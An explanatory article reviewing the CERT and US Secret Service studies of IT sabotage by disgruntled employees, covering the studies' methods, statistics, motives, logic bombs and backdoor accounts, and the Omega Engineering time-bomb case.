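# The CERT and US Secret Service studies of IT sabotage by insiders

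## What did CERT and the Secret Service study, and how?

The Insider Threat Study examined people who used computers to harm their current or former employers. The CERT Program, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, ran it jointly with the United States Secret Service. They started in January 2002, identified about 150 incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002, and published four reports from 2004 to 2008. The May 2005 report deals only with sabotage and covers 49 incidents in which someone set out to damage an employer's data, systems, business or reputation, or to hurt a particular person. System administrators, programmers and other technical staff carried out most of them. CERT later used 30 of the 49 cases to build MERIT, a set of models of how sabotage develops over time.

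Some of the 49 incidents were small. A city employee who had been passed over for promotion to finance director deleted files from his own and a coworker's computers the day before the new director took office, and the city let him resign without charges. Others went on for weeks. An application developer who lost his job just before Christmas logged in with a former coworker's password, put pornographic images on the company's web pages, and emailed customers their own usernames and passwords. Six weeks later he came back, reset every network password and falsified 4,000 pricing records.

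### Why a security group and a protection agency worked together

The US Department of Defense set up CERT in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, caused havoc on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006, *A Risk Mitigation Model*). CERT's staff knew how intruders get into networks and how systems survive attacks. They had also begun to study insiders in the military services with the Defense Personnel Security Research Center.

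The Secret Service brought expertise in threat assessment, which means identifying people who may do harm, judging how serious the risk is, and managing it before they can act. It had created the National Threat Assessment Center in 2000. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* (2005), the press release for the sabotage report, names two earlier studies by the center: the Exceptional Case Study Project, on attacks against public officials and public figures, and the Safe School Initiative, on attacks in schools. In both, researchers started from known attackers and looked for thinking and behaviour that someone might have noticed beforehand. The Insider Threat Study adopted this design, along with the expectation that visible signs precede an attack.

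The Secret Service also had practical reasons to be interested, because it investigates financial and computer fraud and attacks on banking and telecommunications networks, and a sabotaged computer system can endanger the people it protects. In *Insider Threat Study*, the first of the four reports, Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) listed earlier workshops, annual surveys and a set of in-depth case studies of technical staff. They wrote that none of this research had examined the same incidents from both the behavioural and the technical side. The Department of Homeland Security paid part of the cost of the CERT and Secret Service research in fiscal years 2003 and 2004.

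### What counts as an insider, and as sabotage

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. The laid-off developer counts even though he had no right to be on the network when he attacked it, because he knew the network from his job. To be included in the study, an insider also had to have deliberately exceeded or misused access in a way that affected the security of the organisation's data, systems or daily business. This excludes carelessness, however serious the results, and hackers with no past connection to the victim.

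IT sabotage is an insider's use of computers with the main aim of harming the organisation or a particular person. Cappelli and colleagues distinguish it from fraud, which is obtaining property or services through deception, and from theft of information, which is taking confidential or proprietary material. In CERT's cases, the typical fraudster was a current employee in a non-technical post, as likely to be a woman as a man, who used ordinary commands during working hours. The typical information thief was also a current employee, but almost half of these thieves had already accepted another job.

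The three categories differ in the insider's aim, and the technique hardly matters. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) explain in *Insider Threat Study*, the report on the IT and telecommunications sector, that the researchers recorded aim (such as ruining a company's reputation) separately from motive (such as revenge). So a person can commit sabotage without a grudge. The 49 cases include a well-regarded employee who cut cables and reformatted disks on his own project to hide that he was missing his deadlines. They also include a sole system administrator who resigned without warning and withheld the passwords until his employer met his financial demands, which comes close to extortion for profit. Still, selecting only cases with intent to harm brings in many angry people, and this explains some of the revenge in the 2005 findings.

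A privileged user is someone with more than ordinary control of a system, usually a system, network or database administrator. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) note in *Insider Threat Study*, the sabotage report, that these users can create accounts and decide what other users may do. This makes them a special problem, because an organisation that wants to limit them often depends on them to apply the limits.

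### Four reports on overlapping cases

All four reports are titled *Insider Threat Study*, with different subtitles. The last, by Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008), covered the government sector.

| Subject | Published | Authors | Incidents | Type of crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | August 2004 | Randazzo and colleagues | 23 | 15 fraud, 4 theft, 4 sabotage |
| Sabotage in all sectors | May 2005 | Keeney and colleagues | 49 | 49 sabotage |
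| IT and telecommunications | January 2008 | Kowalski and colleagues | 52 | 24 sabotage, 11 theft, 8 fraud, 6 sabotage with theft, 3 fraud with theft |
| Government | January 2008 | Kowalski and colleagues | 36 | 21 fraud, 9 sabotage, 3 theft, 3 sabotage with theft |

The incidents in the table add up to 160, but this total counts some more than once because the sabotage report shares cases with the other three. Counting each incident once gives roughly 117, which includes the 111 in the three sector reports and about six acts of sabotage not in those reports. Cappelli and colleagues gave a total of 116 in November 2006. The often-quoted 150 (149, to be exact) is the number of cases the researchers identified, but the published findings use fewer. In the government sector, for instance, they found 53 reported cases and dropped 17 because the culprit was not an insider or they could not get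 information.

Three of the reports follow the US government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, the industries and services it considers vital to the country. The sabotage report covers cases across sectors because a sector is a poor guide to this kind of crime. Most of the 23 banking incidents were fraud, and the usual culprit had little technical skill, but people in technical posts committed all four acts of sabotage. An average over the whole sector hides this difference. By 2006 CERT was sorting its cases by type of malicious activity more generally. Its researchers explained in the *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006), a handbook from the Internet Security Alliance (ISA), that they now thought this important.

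### From the damage back to the idea

The researchers began by searching the Lexis-Nexis news databases, the Lexis court databases and the Secret Service's files on computer fraud. They kept an incident if it happened in the United States between 1996 and 2002, an insider committed it, and the victim belonged to one of 13 critical infrastructure sectors. If a company fitted several sectors, they classified it by its main line of business.

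The researchers then collected material on each case, which could include police and federal investigative reports, court records, arrest records, mental health records, other people's accounts of the insider, and news articles. They used it to trace the incident backward from the first harm to when the insider first had the idea of doing it, and noted what the insider had done and said along the way, both on and off the computer.

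Such documents often contain little about office life, so the researchers tried to add at least one interview per case. For the sabotage report, they spoke to representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutorial agencies, and to one of the insiders. During one conference call for the study, a coworker of a dismissed network manager mentioned that the manager had phoned him before the attack to say that he had secret ways into the network and would use them to take it down. The company's vice president of information services had not heard this before.

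Finally, researchers from both organisations used what they had to answer several hundred set questions about each case, in eight groups:

- the components of the incident
- its detection and the identification of the insider
- planning and communication beforehand
- the harm to the organisation
- the response of the organisation and of law enforcement
- the characteristics of the insider and of the organisation
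- the insider's background and history
- the insider's technical skills and interests

The percentages in the reports come from the researchers' answers to questions about each case. The method is sound as far as it goes, and few earlier studies of insiders had drawn on such varied records. One weakness is that the methodology sections do not report how often two researchers, working separately, gave the same answer to the same question. This omission matters little for questions such as whether an attacker used remote access, but much more for whether he had behaved in a "concerning" way.

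The other weakness is that the researchers heard directly from only about half of the victim organisations and one of the 49 attackers. Keeney and colleagues' claim that 85% of the insiders did not consider how severe the consequences might be must therefore rest largely on confessions, court records and second-hand accounts, as must claims about when an idea "first occurred" to someone.

### The 49 cases, and how to read their percentages

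The sabotage report gives its victims' sectors as percentages, which convert to 31 organisations in information and telecommunications (63%), eight in government, four in banking and finance, two each in food and public health, and one each in defence and in postal services and shipping. Private companies made up 82% of the victims. None came from energy, water, transport, emergency services, agriculture or the chemical industry, which are also on the government's list of critical infrastructure. The victims in the sector report on IT and telecommunications included internet service providers, online retailers, equipment makers, newspapers and technical consultancies.

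Most of the organisations were also modest in size. Keeney and colleagues knew the number of employees for 46 of the 49. Of those, 27 had 500 or fewer, including 19 with no more than 100, and seven had over 50,000. The incidents were spread fairly evenly over the period, at five to nine a year. There were clusters in California (eight), Florida (seven) and Washington State (five).

With 49 cases, each case is worth about two percentage points, so the 2% of victims in the defence industry is a single firm, and the gap between 57% and 61% is two incidents. Keeney and colleagues calculated each percentage only over the cases for which they had an answer, and added a footnote when more than 10% of the cases lacked one. For example, they report that 31% of the insiders had a record of disciplinary action, which is 13 of the 42 for whom they had data. Across all 49 insiders, the share would be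 between 27% and 41%, depending on how many of the other seven had been disciplined.

Percentages of a subgroup need the most care because the subgroup can be very small. In 20% of the cases the insider threatened harm directly, and 78% of those insiders did so verbally, which is most likely seven people out of nine. The percentages in a list do not always add up to 100, since an insider could have several motives. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 49 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way for a figure of 50%.

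Keeney and colleagues write that their cases "may or may not be representative" of those that never reached the media, the courts or the Secret Service. Organisations leave incidents unreported because the damage seems too small to prosecute, they lack evidence, or they fear bad publicity. Randazzo and colleagues had been blunter the year before, writing that the study could not provide information about unreported cases.

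The researchers drew their cases from court databases, crime news and the files of a law enforcement agency, which helps explain why 90 per cent of the 49 insiders faced criminal charges. That figure does not measure a saboteur's chance of prosecution, because sabotage that a company settled privately or mistook for an ordinary breakdown was unlikely to be included. The researchers also had no comparison group of employees who had similar troubles at work but did not commit sabotage.

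Keeney and colleagues still thought the cases worth analysing as evidence about crimes that insiders had committed. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, who built the MERIT models on this material, described a similar limit in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008). They wrote that comparing cases cannot support confident claims about all sabotage, but can help explain the circumstances in which these particular attacks arose.

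## Who were the saboteurs, and what set them off?

Most of the 49 insiders were men in technical jobs, and most had already left the organisation they attacked. Nearly all acted after a particular event, most often losing their job.

Keeney and colleagues calculated some of their percentages over a subgroup. For example, their four percentages for technical jobs give whole numbers of people only if they are shares of the 42 insiders who held such jobs. The percentages for triggering events fit only the 45 insiders who had such an event. On that basis, the main figures convert to numbers of people as follows.

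| Finding | Published share | Share of | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 86% | all insiders | 42 |
| System administrator | 38% | technical staff | 16 |
| Programmer | 21% | technical staff | 9 |
| Engineer | 14% | technical staff | 6 |
| IT specialist | 14% | technical staff | 6 |
| Had left before the attack | 59% | all insiders | 29 |
| Fired | 48% | former staff | 14 |
| Resigned | 38% | former staff | 11 |
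| Laid off | 7% | former staff | 2 |
| Acted after a specific event or series of events | 92% | all insiders | 45 |
| Dismissal | 47% | insiders with a trigger | 21 |
| Dispute with a current or former employer | 20% | insiders with a trigger | 9 |
| Demotion or transfer | 13% | insiders with a trigger | 6 |

System administrators made up about a third of the group. Of the seven insiders without technical jobs, five held professional posts, such as editor, manager or auditor, and two worked in customer service. Most of the insiders were full-time employees, and a few were part-timers, contractors or temporary staff. About nine in ten received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. This largely explains the job titles, since it is hard to sabotage a system without access to it.

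Eleven of the former staff, more than a third, had resigned, at least formally by choice. An employer that worries only about the people it fires would not have worried about them.

### Why the authors say there is no profile

All but two of the 49 saboteurs were men. Their ages ranged from 17 to 60, with an average of 32 among the 43 whose age was known. They came from a variety of racial and ethnic backgrounds, and about as many were married as had never married. Thirty per cent had an arrest record: 18% for violent offences, 11% for offences involving alcohol or drugs, and 11% for theft. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether 30% is high for a group of mostly young men.

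Although 96% of the attackers were male and 86% held technical jobs, Keeney and colleagues conclude that there is "no demographic 'profile'" of a malicious insider. They argue that the exceptions are too varied. The attackers included teenagers and people near retirement, women as well as men, temporary as well as permanent staff, and people in jobs from graphic artist to executive. Keeney and colleagues want staff to watch instead for behaviour such as threatening the organisation, bragging about the damage one could do to it, or trying to get other people's passwords.

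A stronger reason, which they do not spell out, is that a trait most saboteurs share is useless for finding them if most of their colleagues share it too. A company looking for technical men in their early thirties would pick out much of its IT department. The study also cannot show whether men are more inclined to sabotage than women or simply held most of the jobs that made it possible.

In 2006 Cappelli and colleagues summed up the typical saboteur as a male former employee from a highly technical position. That is a fair description of the group, but it causes trouble when people use it to judge individuals. In May 2005 FCW, a trade publication for US government IT staff, covered the study in an article called *Revenge of the nerds*. It opened with "Hell hath no fury like a computer geek scorned," but later passed on the advice to recognise malicious insiders by what they do.

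CERT later moved partway back towards a profile, though a psychological one. Moore and colleagues wrote that "personal predispositions" explain why some insiders attack while coworkers in the same conditions do not. They meant serious mental health disorders, poor social skills and decision-making, and a history of breaking rules. They reported that all the insiders in the MERIT cases showed the influence of such predispositions, but in the slides by Cappelli and colleagues the figure is 60% of the cases, with the other 40% unknown. Even if the true figure were 100%, it would not support the explanation, because some coworkers who did not attack may have been just as prone to panic attacks or quarrels.

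### Events and motives

Keeney and colleagues' main finding about triggers is that a negative work-related event set off "most" of the insiders. Their figure of 92% covers any specific event or series of events, but Moore and colleagues and FCW later reported it as the share who attacked after a negative event at work. The three kinds of work event that Keeney and colleagues name account for 36 of the 45 triggers. They do not describe the other nine, which may also have been related to work, but the stresses and triggers that Cappelli and colleagues listed in the MERIT cases include a divorce and a death in the family. The share of all 49 insiders who reacted to something at work is therefore between 73% and 92%.

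The label "dismissal" is also imprecise. Dismissal was the trigger in 21 cases, but employers had fired or laid off only 16 of the insiders by the time they attacked. The rest may have known that dismissal was coming, or their contracts may have ended.

An insider may turn against an employer before being dismissed, even if the damage comes afterwards. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built and run its network alone, and was angry when his role shrank. While he still worked there, he planted a logic bomb, which is malicious code set to run later. The company then fired him for abusing his coworkers, and the code went off after he had gone.

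In other cases the attack came hours after the event. One company asked its graphic artist to create its website after noticing that he was good with computers and programming. A few months later it reprimanded him for absenteeism, and the president told him the company planned to suspend him. Later that day he connected to the company's network from outside, deleted information, and added his own text and images to the website. He later admitted to law enforcement that he did it because he was angry about the suspension.

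His case fits the pattern people tend to expect, with a poor attendance record, a reprimand and a burst of temper. But it also shows that a job title may reveal little about the harm an employee can do. The company had hired him as an artist, then casually put him in charge of the website, which let him damage it. The president told him of the suspension while he could still retaliate, so nobody had time to notice a change in his mood.

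Revenge was at least part of the motive for 41 of the 49 insiders (84%). Twenty (41%) wanted to address a grievance or some other issue. Six (12%) wanted respect or acknowledgement, six were dissatisfied with company policies, and six were dissatisfied with company culture. More than half of the insiders (57%) had several motives.

The six who objected to company policies come closest to sabotage as protest. Keeney and colleagues do not describe the policies or say whether any of the six acted on that motive alone. Overlapping motives were common, so it would be unwise to treat the six as a separate type of saboteur.

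Before the attack, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, and in 92% of those cases it concerned work, including grudges against supervisors and coworkers. So nearly four in five had a work grievance. Sabotage can also have other motives, as when one employee wrecked his own project to hide his missed deadlines.

### What the insiders had expected

In the 30 MERIT cases, CERT's researchers also looked at what each insider had been counting on. Moore and colleagues define an unmet expectation as someone's unsatisfied assumption that the organisation will or will not do something, or that a condition will or will not exist. The case files contain several kinds:

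- **Control.** An insider expected to run the organisation's computers and network, and managers took that control away or never gave it to him.
- **Money.** An insider expected a certain bonus and received less because of the company's finances.
- **Privileges.** An insider was used to doing as he liked on the company's systems, such as storing personal files, until a manager reprimanded him for it.
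- **Promotion.** An insider expected a better job and did not get it, like the city employee who wanted to be finance director.

These disappointments could follow one another quickly. One temporary employee with administrator access applied for a permanent position and was rejected. He sent an angry email and lost his temporary job because of it. Nobody changed the administrator passwords, so he could still log in, and he deleted accounts, changed passwords and cleared the security logs.

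An unmet expectation can contribute to sabotage even if it was unreasonable or the employer did nothing wrong. A company may have no choice but to cut bonuses in a bad year. Moore and colleagues also give the example of a new supervisor who suddenly enforces existing rules on computer use. An employee who has ignored those rules for years experiences this as a loss. MERIT's central loop, in which lenient management raises expectations until something curbs them, grew out of cases like these.

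The idea of an unmet expectation is too broad. Cappelli and colleagues' list of unmet expectations in the cases also includes privacy, deadlines, a supervisor's demands, relations with coworkers, an insider's overestimate of his own abilities, and access to information after dismissal. Almost everyone with a job could find something on that list that applies to them. Moore and colleagues' statement that every insider in the MERIT cases had an unmet expectation is therefore less striking than it sounds. It also rests on fewer cases than it appears to, since the earlier slides give the same 100% with a note that data existed for only 25 cases.

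The concept is still useful for describing what these people were angry about. It helps managers recognize moments when someone may feel robbed, such as when a system is taken over from the person who built it. It is harder to tell whether the disappointment caused the attack.

### The database expert

The definition also groups very different complaints together, as one of the longest case histories in the 2005 report shows. A woman had worked for her organisation for more than four years and was the acknowledged expert on its databases. She had excellent performance reviews and management commendations, and her managers had nominated her for the executive training programme.

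She then filed several complaints with human resources about her male supervisor and male coworkers. She said the coworkers had made sexual remarks, overridden her technical decisions about databases, and contacted her team's contractors about her projects without telling her. Human resources did nothing, and the coworkers carried on. Over the next two years her reviews declined sharply and her employer demoted her. When she complained again, this time to her supervisor, her employer suspended her for insubordination. Almost a year after her written complaint to human resources, she resigned and took a job elsewhere.

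Two months later she learned that her old employer had sent her new one only the recent, negative reviews. She logged in through one of several shared database administrator accounts and deleted critical parts of the organisation's Oracle database. The backups happened to be failing at the time, and 115 employees spent a total of 1,800 hours recovering the data and re-entering what was missing.

None of this excuses the attack, which mostly hurt people who had to retype records, but it complicates the picture of the saboteur as a difficult employee. Her record showed a demotion, declining performance, a suspension for insubordination and a string of complaints. All of this came after a period in which she had been one of the organisation's better employees, and much of it followed her attempt to use the proper channel by going to human resources, which made no difference. Keeney and colleagues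 recommend formal grievance procedures to reduce the motive for sabotage, but these help only if someone acts on the grievances.

The later CERT material is hard to reconcile with her story. Cappelli and colleagues list an "EEO complaint" (one about equal employment opportunity) among the behavioural precursors in the cases, along with drug use, absence and poor hygiene. They also illustrate personal predispositions with a database administrator whose supervisor and coworkers undermined her authority. Only two of the 49 were women, so this is almost certainly the same person. Cappelli and colleagues may have known things about her that Keeney and colleagues left out. Even so, an employer who took the list literally would become more suspicious of people for reporting discrimination, which would give them another grievance.

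### How much colleagues saw

Other people saw 57% of the insiders as disgruntled, while 85% held a grievance. Even if everyone seen as disgruntled had a grievance, about a third of the insiders with grievances, a dozen or more people, did not seem disgruntled to others. The gap may have been wider before the attacks, since most of the evidence dates from afterwards, when it is easy to remember a former colleague as bitter.

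Cappelli, Desai and colleagues later wrote in *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)* that 57% of the insiders "were disgruntled", without saying that this was how others perceived them. A reader would naturally conclude that the other 43% were content. In the same paper, they worried that practitioners would read the study's results as stand-alone statistics.

An organisation relying on colleagues to report discontent would have missed at least that third, even if they had reported everything they noticed. Some people hide their resentment, and others' complaints may sound too ordinary to remember. Colleagues noticed troubling conduct more often, in 80% of cases, but lateness or a quarrel does not show that a person feels cheated.

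Managers often knew what had happened to the insider, and when, without hearing it from a colleague. In about 27 of the 45 cases with a trigger, they had decided to dismiss, demote or transfer the insider, and in nine more the trigger was a dispute with the employer.

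## How did they prepare and carry out the attacks?

Most of the 49 insiders logged in with their own password, a colleague's or one shared by a team, and did the damage with ordinary commands. Fewer of the attacks involved hidden code or secret accounts, but some of the most destructive ones did.

### Logic bombs and backdoor accounts

A logic bomb, like the one the administrator at the defence manufacturer planted, can run at a set time or when a particular event occurs on the system. Keeney and colleagues call the kind that runs at a set time, once or repeatedly, a "time bomb". A backdoor is an unauthorised way into a system, known only to the person who installed it. One form is a backdoor account, a working username and password that belong to no legitimate user.

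Logic bombs and backdoor accounts both let insiders do harm after losing their authorized access. An employer normally closes an administrator's accounts when it dismisses him, but a logic bomb is already on the system and runs without him. A backdoor account stays open because the employer closes only the accounts it knows about. To use one, the insider still has to reach the network, usually from outside, but he can choose when to act and what to do.

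A logic bomb goes off unless someone removes it, whereas an insider with a backdoor account can call off the attack by not logging in. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Spotlight On*, a CERT note on insiders who used programming techniques, describe a system administrator who feared layoffs and hid code on his company's servers to run on his next birthday, about six months away. It would have wiped critical data from more than 70 servers. He kept his job in the layoffs a few days later but left the code in place, and a month afterwards he modified it. A programming error kept it from running on the birthday. He allegedly corrected the error and set the code for the following year, but another administrator found it a few months before the date while investigating a system error.

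Cappelli and Montelibano's *Combat IT Sabotage* (2011) lists both devices as "unknown access paths", the MERIT model's term for routes to a critical system that the organisation does not know the insider has.

### Planning and skill

The researchers found evidence that about 62% of the insiders (29 people) had planned to harm the organisation. Twenty-three (47%) prepared overtly, for example by stealing copies of backups. Only 13 (27%) made technical preparations, such as building and testing a logic bomb, sabotaging backups or installing a backdoor.

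It is unclear from Keeney and colleagues' wording whether the 27% is a share of all the cases or only of those with overt preparation, which would make it six people. It is more likely a share of all the cases, because about ten insiders attacked through an account they had secretly created.

In 18 cases the planning was noticeable, and in 16 of those at least part of it was noticeable online.

Most of the attacks were simple. Thirty insiders (61%) used only methods that the researchers classed as relatively unsophisticated: ordinary user commands, physical access, or getting information out of other people. The other 19 used at least one method classed as more sophisticated, a category broad enough to include any script or program.

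Most of the insiders probably could have carried out more sophisticated attacks. Of the 28 whose coding ability was known, 24 could write code or scripts. The share among all the insiders may be lower, since coding ability is more likely to come up in an investigation if the insider used it. But a skilled insider did not need to write code if the administrator password had not changed since he left. In 57% of the cases, the insiders exploited, or tried to exploit, weaknesses in the organisation's applications, processes or procedures.

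CERT's researchers later wrote, in the chapter *Insider IT Sabotage* of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, that sabotage cases include the most technically sophisticated attacks in their database. This is consistent with the 61% figure, which describes ordinary sabotage cases rather than the most sophisticated ones. The database also includes fraud and theft, which usually take even less skill.

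Simple attacks could still do great harm. One cancer research project kept its data on a single computer with no network connection. When the project dismissed a system administrator, it immediately cancelled his access card. He came back after hours, and when the card failed, another employee assumed it was faulty and let him in. He deleted 18 months of research data, which nobody recovered, according to the later CERT chapter.

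### Who still had access

Most of the insiders hired with privileged access had lost it by the time they attacked. When hired, 57% of the insiders had system administrator access and 33% had other privileged access, percentages consistent with 26 and 15 people in a group of 46.

| Situation at the time of the attack | Hired as administrators | Hired as other privileged users |
|---|---|---|
| Had left, and the employer had disabled their access | 10 | 3 |
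| Had left, but the employer had not disabled their access | 7 | 5 |
| Had left, and the employer let them keep limited access | 2 | 0 |
| Still worked there, with reduced access | 3 | 0 |
| Had risen to administrator access | 0 | 1 |
| Kept their original level of access | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 15 |

Thirty of the 41 had therefore lost the level of access they started with. Keeney and colleagues report that 60% of the other privileged users, or nine of 15, had lost access, but one of those nine had in fact gained it.

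Across all the cases, 43% of the insiders (about 21 people) still had authorised access when they attacked. Employers had already disabled the access of another 31% (about 15). The remaining 26% (about 13) had left, but their employers had not disabled their access. Closing leavers' own accounts on their last day would have stopped at most these 13.

It can also be unclear whether an insider's access was disabled, because one person may have several ways in. One organisation dismissed a system administrator and immediately disabled his account, but forgot his remote access through the firewall and did not change the root password, which gives full control of a Unix system. That evening or soon after, outside business hours, he made the system inaccessible for three days. It is unclear whether the researchers would have counted his access as disabled.

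### The ways in

In 33% of the cases, the insider used another person's username and password, and in 20% he used an account he had created without authorisation. Some insiders used shared accounts, either group accounts such as those for administrators (15%) or company accounts (13%), and 30% used their own usernames and passwords. These figures overlap because 13% of the insiders used more than one kind of account.

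Shared passwords were a weak point because a former employee could still use them after the employer closed his own account. In 17 of the 26 cases with information on this, the organisation did not change its group passwords when an employee left. Informal sharing had the same effect. One company disabled a fired employee's access to the application it used to maintain its clients' websites, but his team had routinely shared passwords for testing. He logged in as his supervisor and made embarrassing changes to the sites, particularly those of high-profile clients.

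While still employed, another insider created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales, without telling them. After the company dismissed him, he used these accounts to log in undetected for two weeks before he attacked. The accounts would not have looked out of place on a list, because all three people had good reason to have one. The lack of warning was typical. In 92% of the cases in which an insider compromised an account, there was no sign of suspicious activity on it before the first incident.

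One company disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but he had logged in from home earlier in the week and left the connection open. Disabling his account prevented new connections but did not end the existing one. He went home, found it still working, and deleted several critical files from the company's manufacturing application. The company lost more than four hours of production and had to reload the data from backups. Another insider had told his managers about a weakness in their system. They never fixed it, and he used it against them after they dismissed him.

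In two cases the employer deliberately left a former employee with limited access. One of them probably involved a support technician who had emailed his employer that he would do an assigned task "with very little effort and no attention to detail". When he resigned, the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later he changed all the administrative passwords through bogus accounts he had created, and deleted the billing system and two internal databases.

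The researchers seem to have known the location of 48 attacks. Insiders carried out 27 of these (56%) entirely by remote access, 17 (35%) entirely from the workplace, and four (8%) from both. Most attacks (58%) took place outside normal working hours. Among organisations with data on remote access, 87% allowed it. Restricting it would have made no difference to the 17 attacks carried out entirely from the workplace.

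A network administrator carried out one of these attacks after his employer reprimanded him and disabled his accounts and remote access. On the next business day he came in to hand over his resignation letter. Before doing so, he got to some restricted workstations, logged in with full control, and planted a time bomb that deleted every file on three company servers several days later. An outside consultant needed five days to recover the files. Two days after that, they were deleted again. On their second visit, the consultants found a destructive script on the three servers, scheduled to run early every Wednesday morning. The company put its total loss at $237,550. A coworker told investigators that he and the administrator had earlier discovered a backdoor on 20 of the restricted workstations.

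The last route was through the company's own product. A programmer added two lines of code to his company's main product, which handled communication between networks, to make it insert the letter "i" at random places in the data. He submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, and later left the company voluntarily. Keeney and colleagues write that he had set the fault to begin more than six months after he left, while Cappelli and colleagues give five months in the 2008 note. There had been no dismissal or dispute to make the company suspicious, and by then few people would have connected the fault with him.

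### Omega Engineering

In July 1996 a software time bomb destroyed the programs that ran the factory of Omega Engineering, a New Jersey manufacturer of industrial measuring and control equipment that supplied NASA and the US Navy. Judge Sloviter (2001) summarised the evidence from both sides for the federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*.

Timothy Lloyd had worked at Omega since 1985 and was its only system administrator. In May 1995 the company moved him from supervising a manufacturing department to a support job. His supervisor, James Ferguson, told him it was a lateral move but later testified that it was a demotion. That September Lloyd installed a network that let Omega keep all its information on one central server. Prosecution witnesses said that in late June 1996 he made staff in his old department save their files to this server and forbade them to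 keep their own backups.

At about the same time, Ferguson decided to dismiss Lloyd. He worried that nobody else could get into the network, so he asked Lloyd to give access to three people, including Ferguson himself. Lloyd never did. On 10 July Omega dismissed Lloyd for physically intimidating colleagues and other trouble with them, and had him escorted out at once.

Three weeks later the server would not start. About 1,200 programs were gone, including the instructions for the manufacturing machines, and the specialists Omega hired could not recover them. One of them, Greg Olson, testified that he had found a time bomb that would delete the files when anyone logged on after 30 July, even if Lloyd was neither there nor connected.

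Olson also found that someone had tested the code on 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996. Lloyd's time cards showed that he had stayed late on those days or shortly before. The U.S. Department of Justice said when announcing his conviction that he had been able to restore the data after the tests and that the company had noticed nothing. The first test took place about four months before Ferguson decided to dismiss him and almost five months before the dismissal itself, so when Omega walked him out of the building in July, it was far too late to prevent the attack.

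The defence argued that an accident or another employee could have deleted the files. It also argued that Lloyd could not have done it because he had no direct access after his dismissal, but this would matter only if he had needed access on the day the files were deleted. Other arguments were stronger. One prosecution witness acknowledged that at least seven employees had the highest level of network access, and defence witnesses testified that the network had almost no security. Nine former employees had never had a problem with Lloyd. Ferguson had warmly recommended him to a prospective employer, though at trial Ferguson claimed that the reference was nothing but lies.

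However, a hard drive from Lloyd's home held the same strings of commands as the time bomb. On the day the server failed, he told the prospective employer that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy". In May 2000 the jury convicted him of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. The trial judge ordered a new trial because a juror had seen a news report about the "Love Bug", an unrelated email virus, during deliberations. The appeals court reversed that decision in October 2001 and reinstated the conviction. Computerworld, in *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*, reported that Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months and ordered to pay more than $2 million in restitution.

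Omega is probably the unnamed defence manufacturer in the 2005 report by Keeney and colleagues, though this is an inference from similarities between the cases. The administrator in the report, like Lloyd, lost his job over his treatment of coworkers. He had put the company's manufacturing software on a single server, and his logic bomb cost more than $10 million and led to some 80 layoffs. Computerworld gave the same figures for Omega. The longest prison term in the study was 41 months, and the highest restitution was $2 million. Secret Service agents also developed the case against Lloyd, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former chief computer network program designer arraigned* (1998), so it would have been in the agency's files.

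Keeney and colleagues write that the insider intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. Elsewhere they describe what seems to be the same incident and identify the coworker as a human resources manager. Sloviter's summary doesn't mention the intimidation, though a Secret Service agent did find two missing backup tapes, both reformatted, at Lloyd's house.

If the two cases are the same, the trial is a useful check on the study. Keeney and colleagues state as a fact that the administrator was angry about his reduced role. Prosecutors argued this at Lloyd's trial, but defence witnesses disputed it, and one thought the new job was a promotion. The jury could convict Lloyd of sabotaging the system without deciding why he did it.

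### CERT's 2008 note on programming techniques

Attacks like the one on Omega are rare in CERT's files. In the 2008 note, Cappelli and colleagues found that insiders had used programming techniques in only 15 of the more than 200 cases in their database. They counted six of the 15 insiders as using logic bombs, although seven of their case summaries describe one. The 15 cases also include fraud and theft. One IT manager at a state agency, for example, disabled an automatic notice to the security office and carried on a fraud for two years.

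Only two of the 15 insiders worked as programmers. Five were system administrators, and the others included two students and a salesman. Ten were still employees when they committed their crimes, whereas 59% of the saboteurs in the 2005 report had already left. This is partly because people plant logic bombs while they still have access, even if the damage comes later. A manager at a credit service firm planted one while on a performance improvement plan. The firm fired him a few weeks later for failing to show up, and at the end of the month his code deleted and altered more than 50,000 debtors' accounts.

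Some insiders attacked because they were unhappy with their pay. A system administrator whose annual bonus was smaller than he expected used his company's standard method of distributing software to spread a logic bomb. It deleted 10 billion files and took down nearly 2,000 servers at the main office and 370 at branches. He may be the former UBS Paine Webber administrator described in *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2006). A computer technician planted a virus on five customers' systems after his employer gave everyone a 25% raise instead of performance bonuses. He thought this failed to reward the hardest workers.

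Logic bombs did not always work. A contractor who was about to lose his work to another firm planted them on five servers, set to go off after he left. Three servers went down, but a system administrator found the code in time to save the other two. Cappelli and colleagues thought the organisation in all 15 cases might have caught the changes earlier if it had checked for unauthorised modifications to critical software. Some did have tools that logged such changes, but either the tools let one person release software without a second person's approval, or nobody audited the logs.

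## How were the attacks discovered, and what did they cost?

Organisations usually discovered the sabotage when something stopped working or looked wrong. Keeney and colleagues report that 63% of the incidents were discovered through an irregularity in information or in a system, and 42% through a system failure. Both played a part in 10%. These percentages are consistent with 48 cases, 45 of which came to light in one or both of these ways. Most organisations started looking for a culprit only after the attack had begun, whatever colleagues had noticed about the insider beforehand.

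"Irregularity" covers anything from a defaced website to an odd pattern of traffic. One organisation left a consultant's administrator login working after his contract ended. The new system administrator noticed unusually early that someone was probing the network and tightened its security. The consultant still got in, installed a tool for controlling computers remotely, and took over more accounts.

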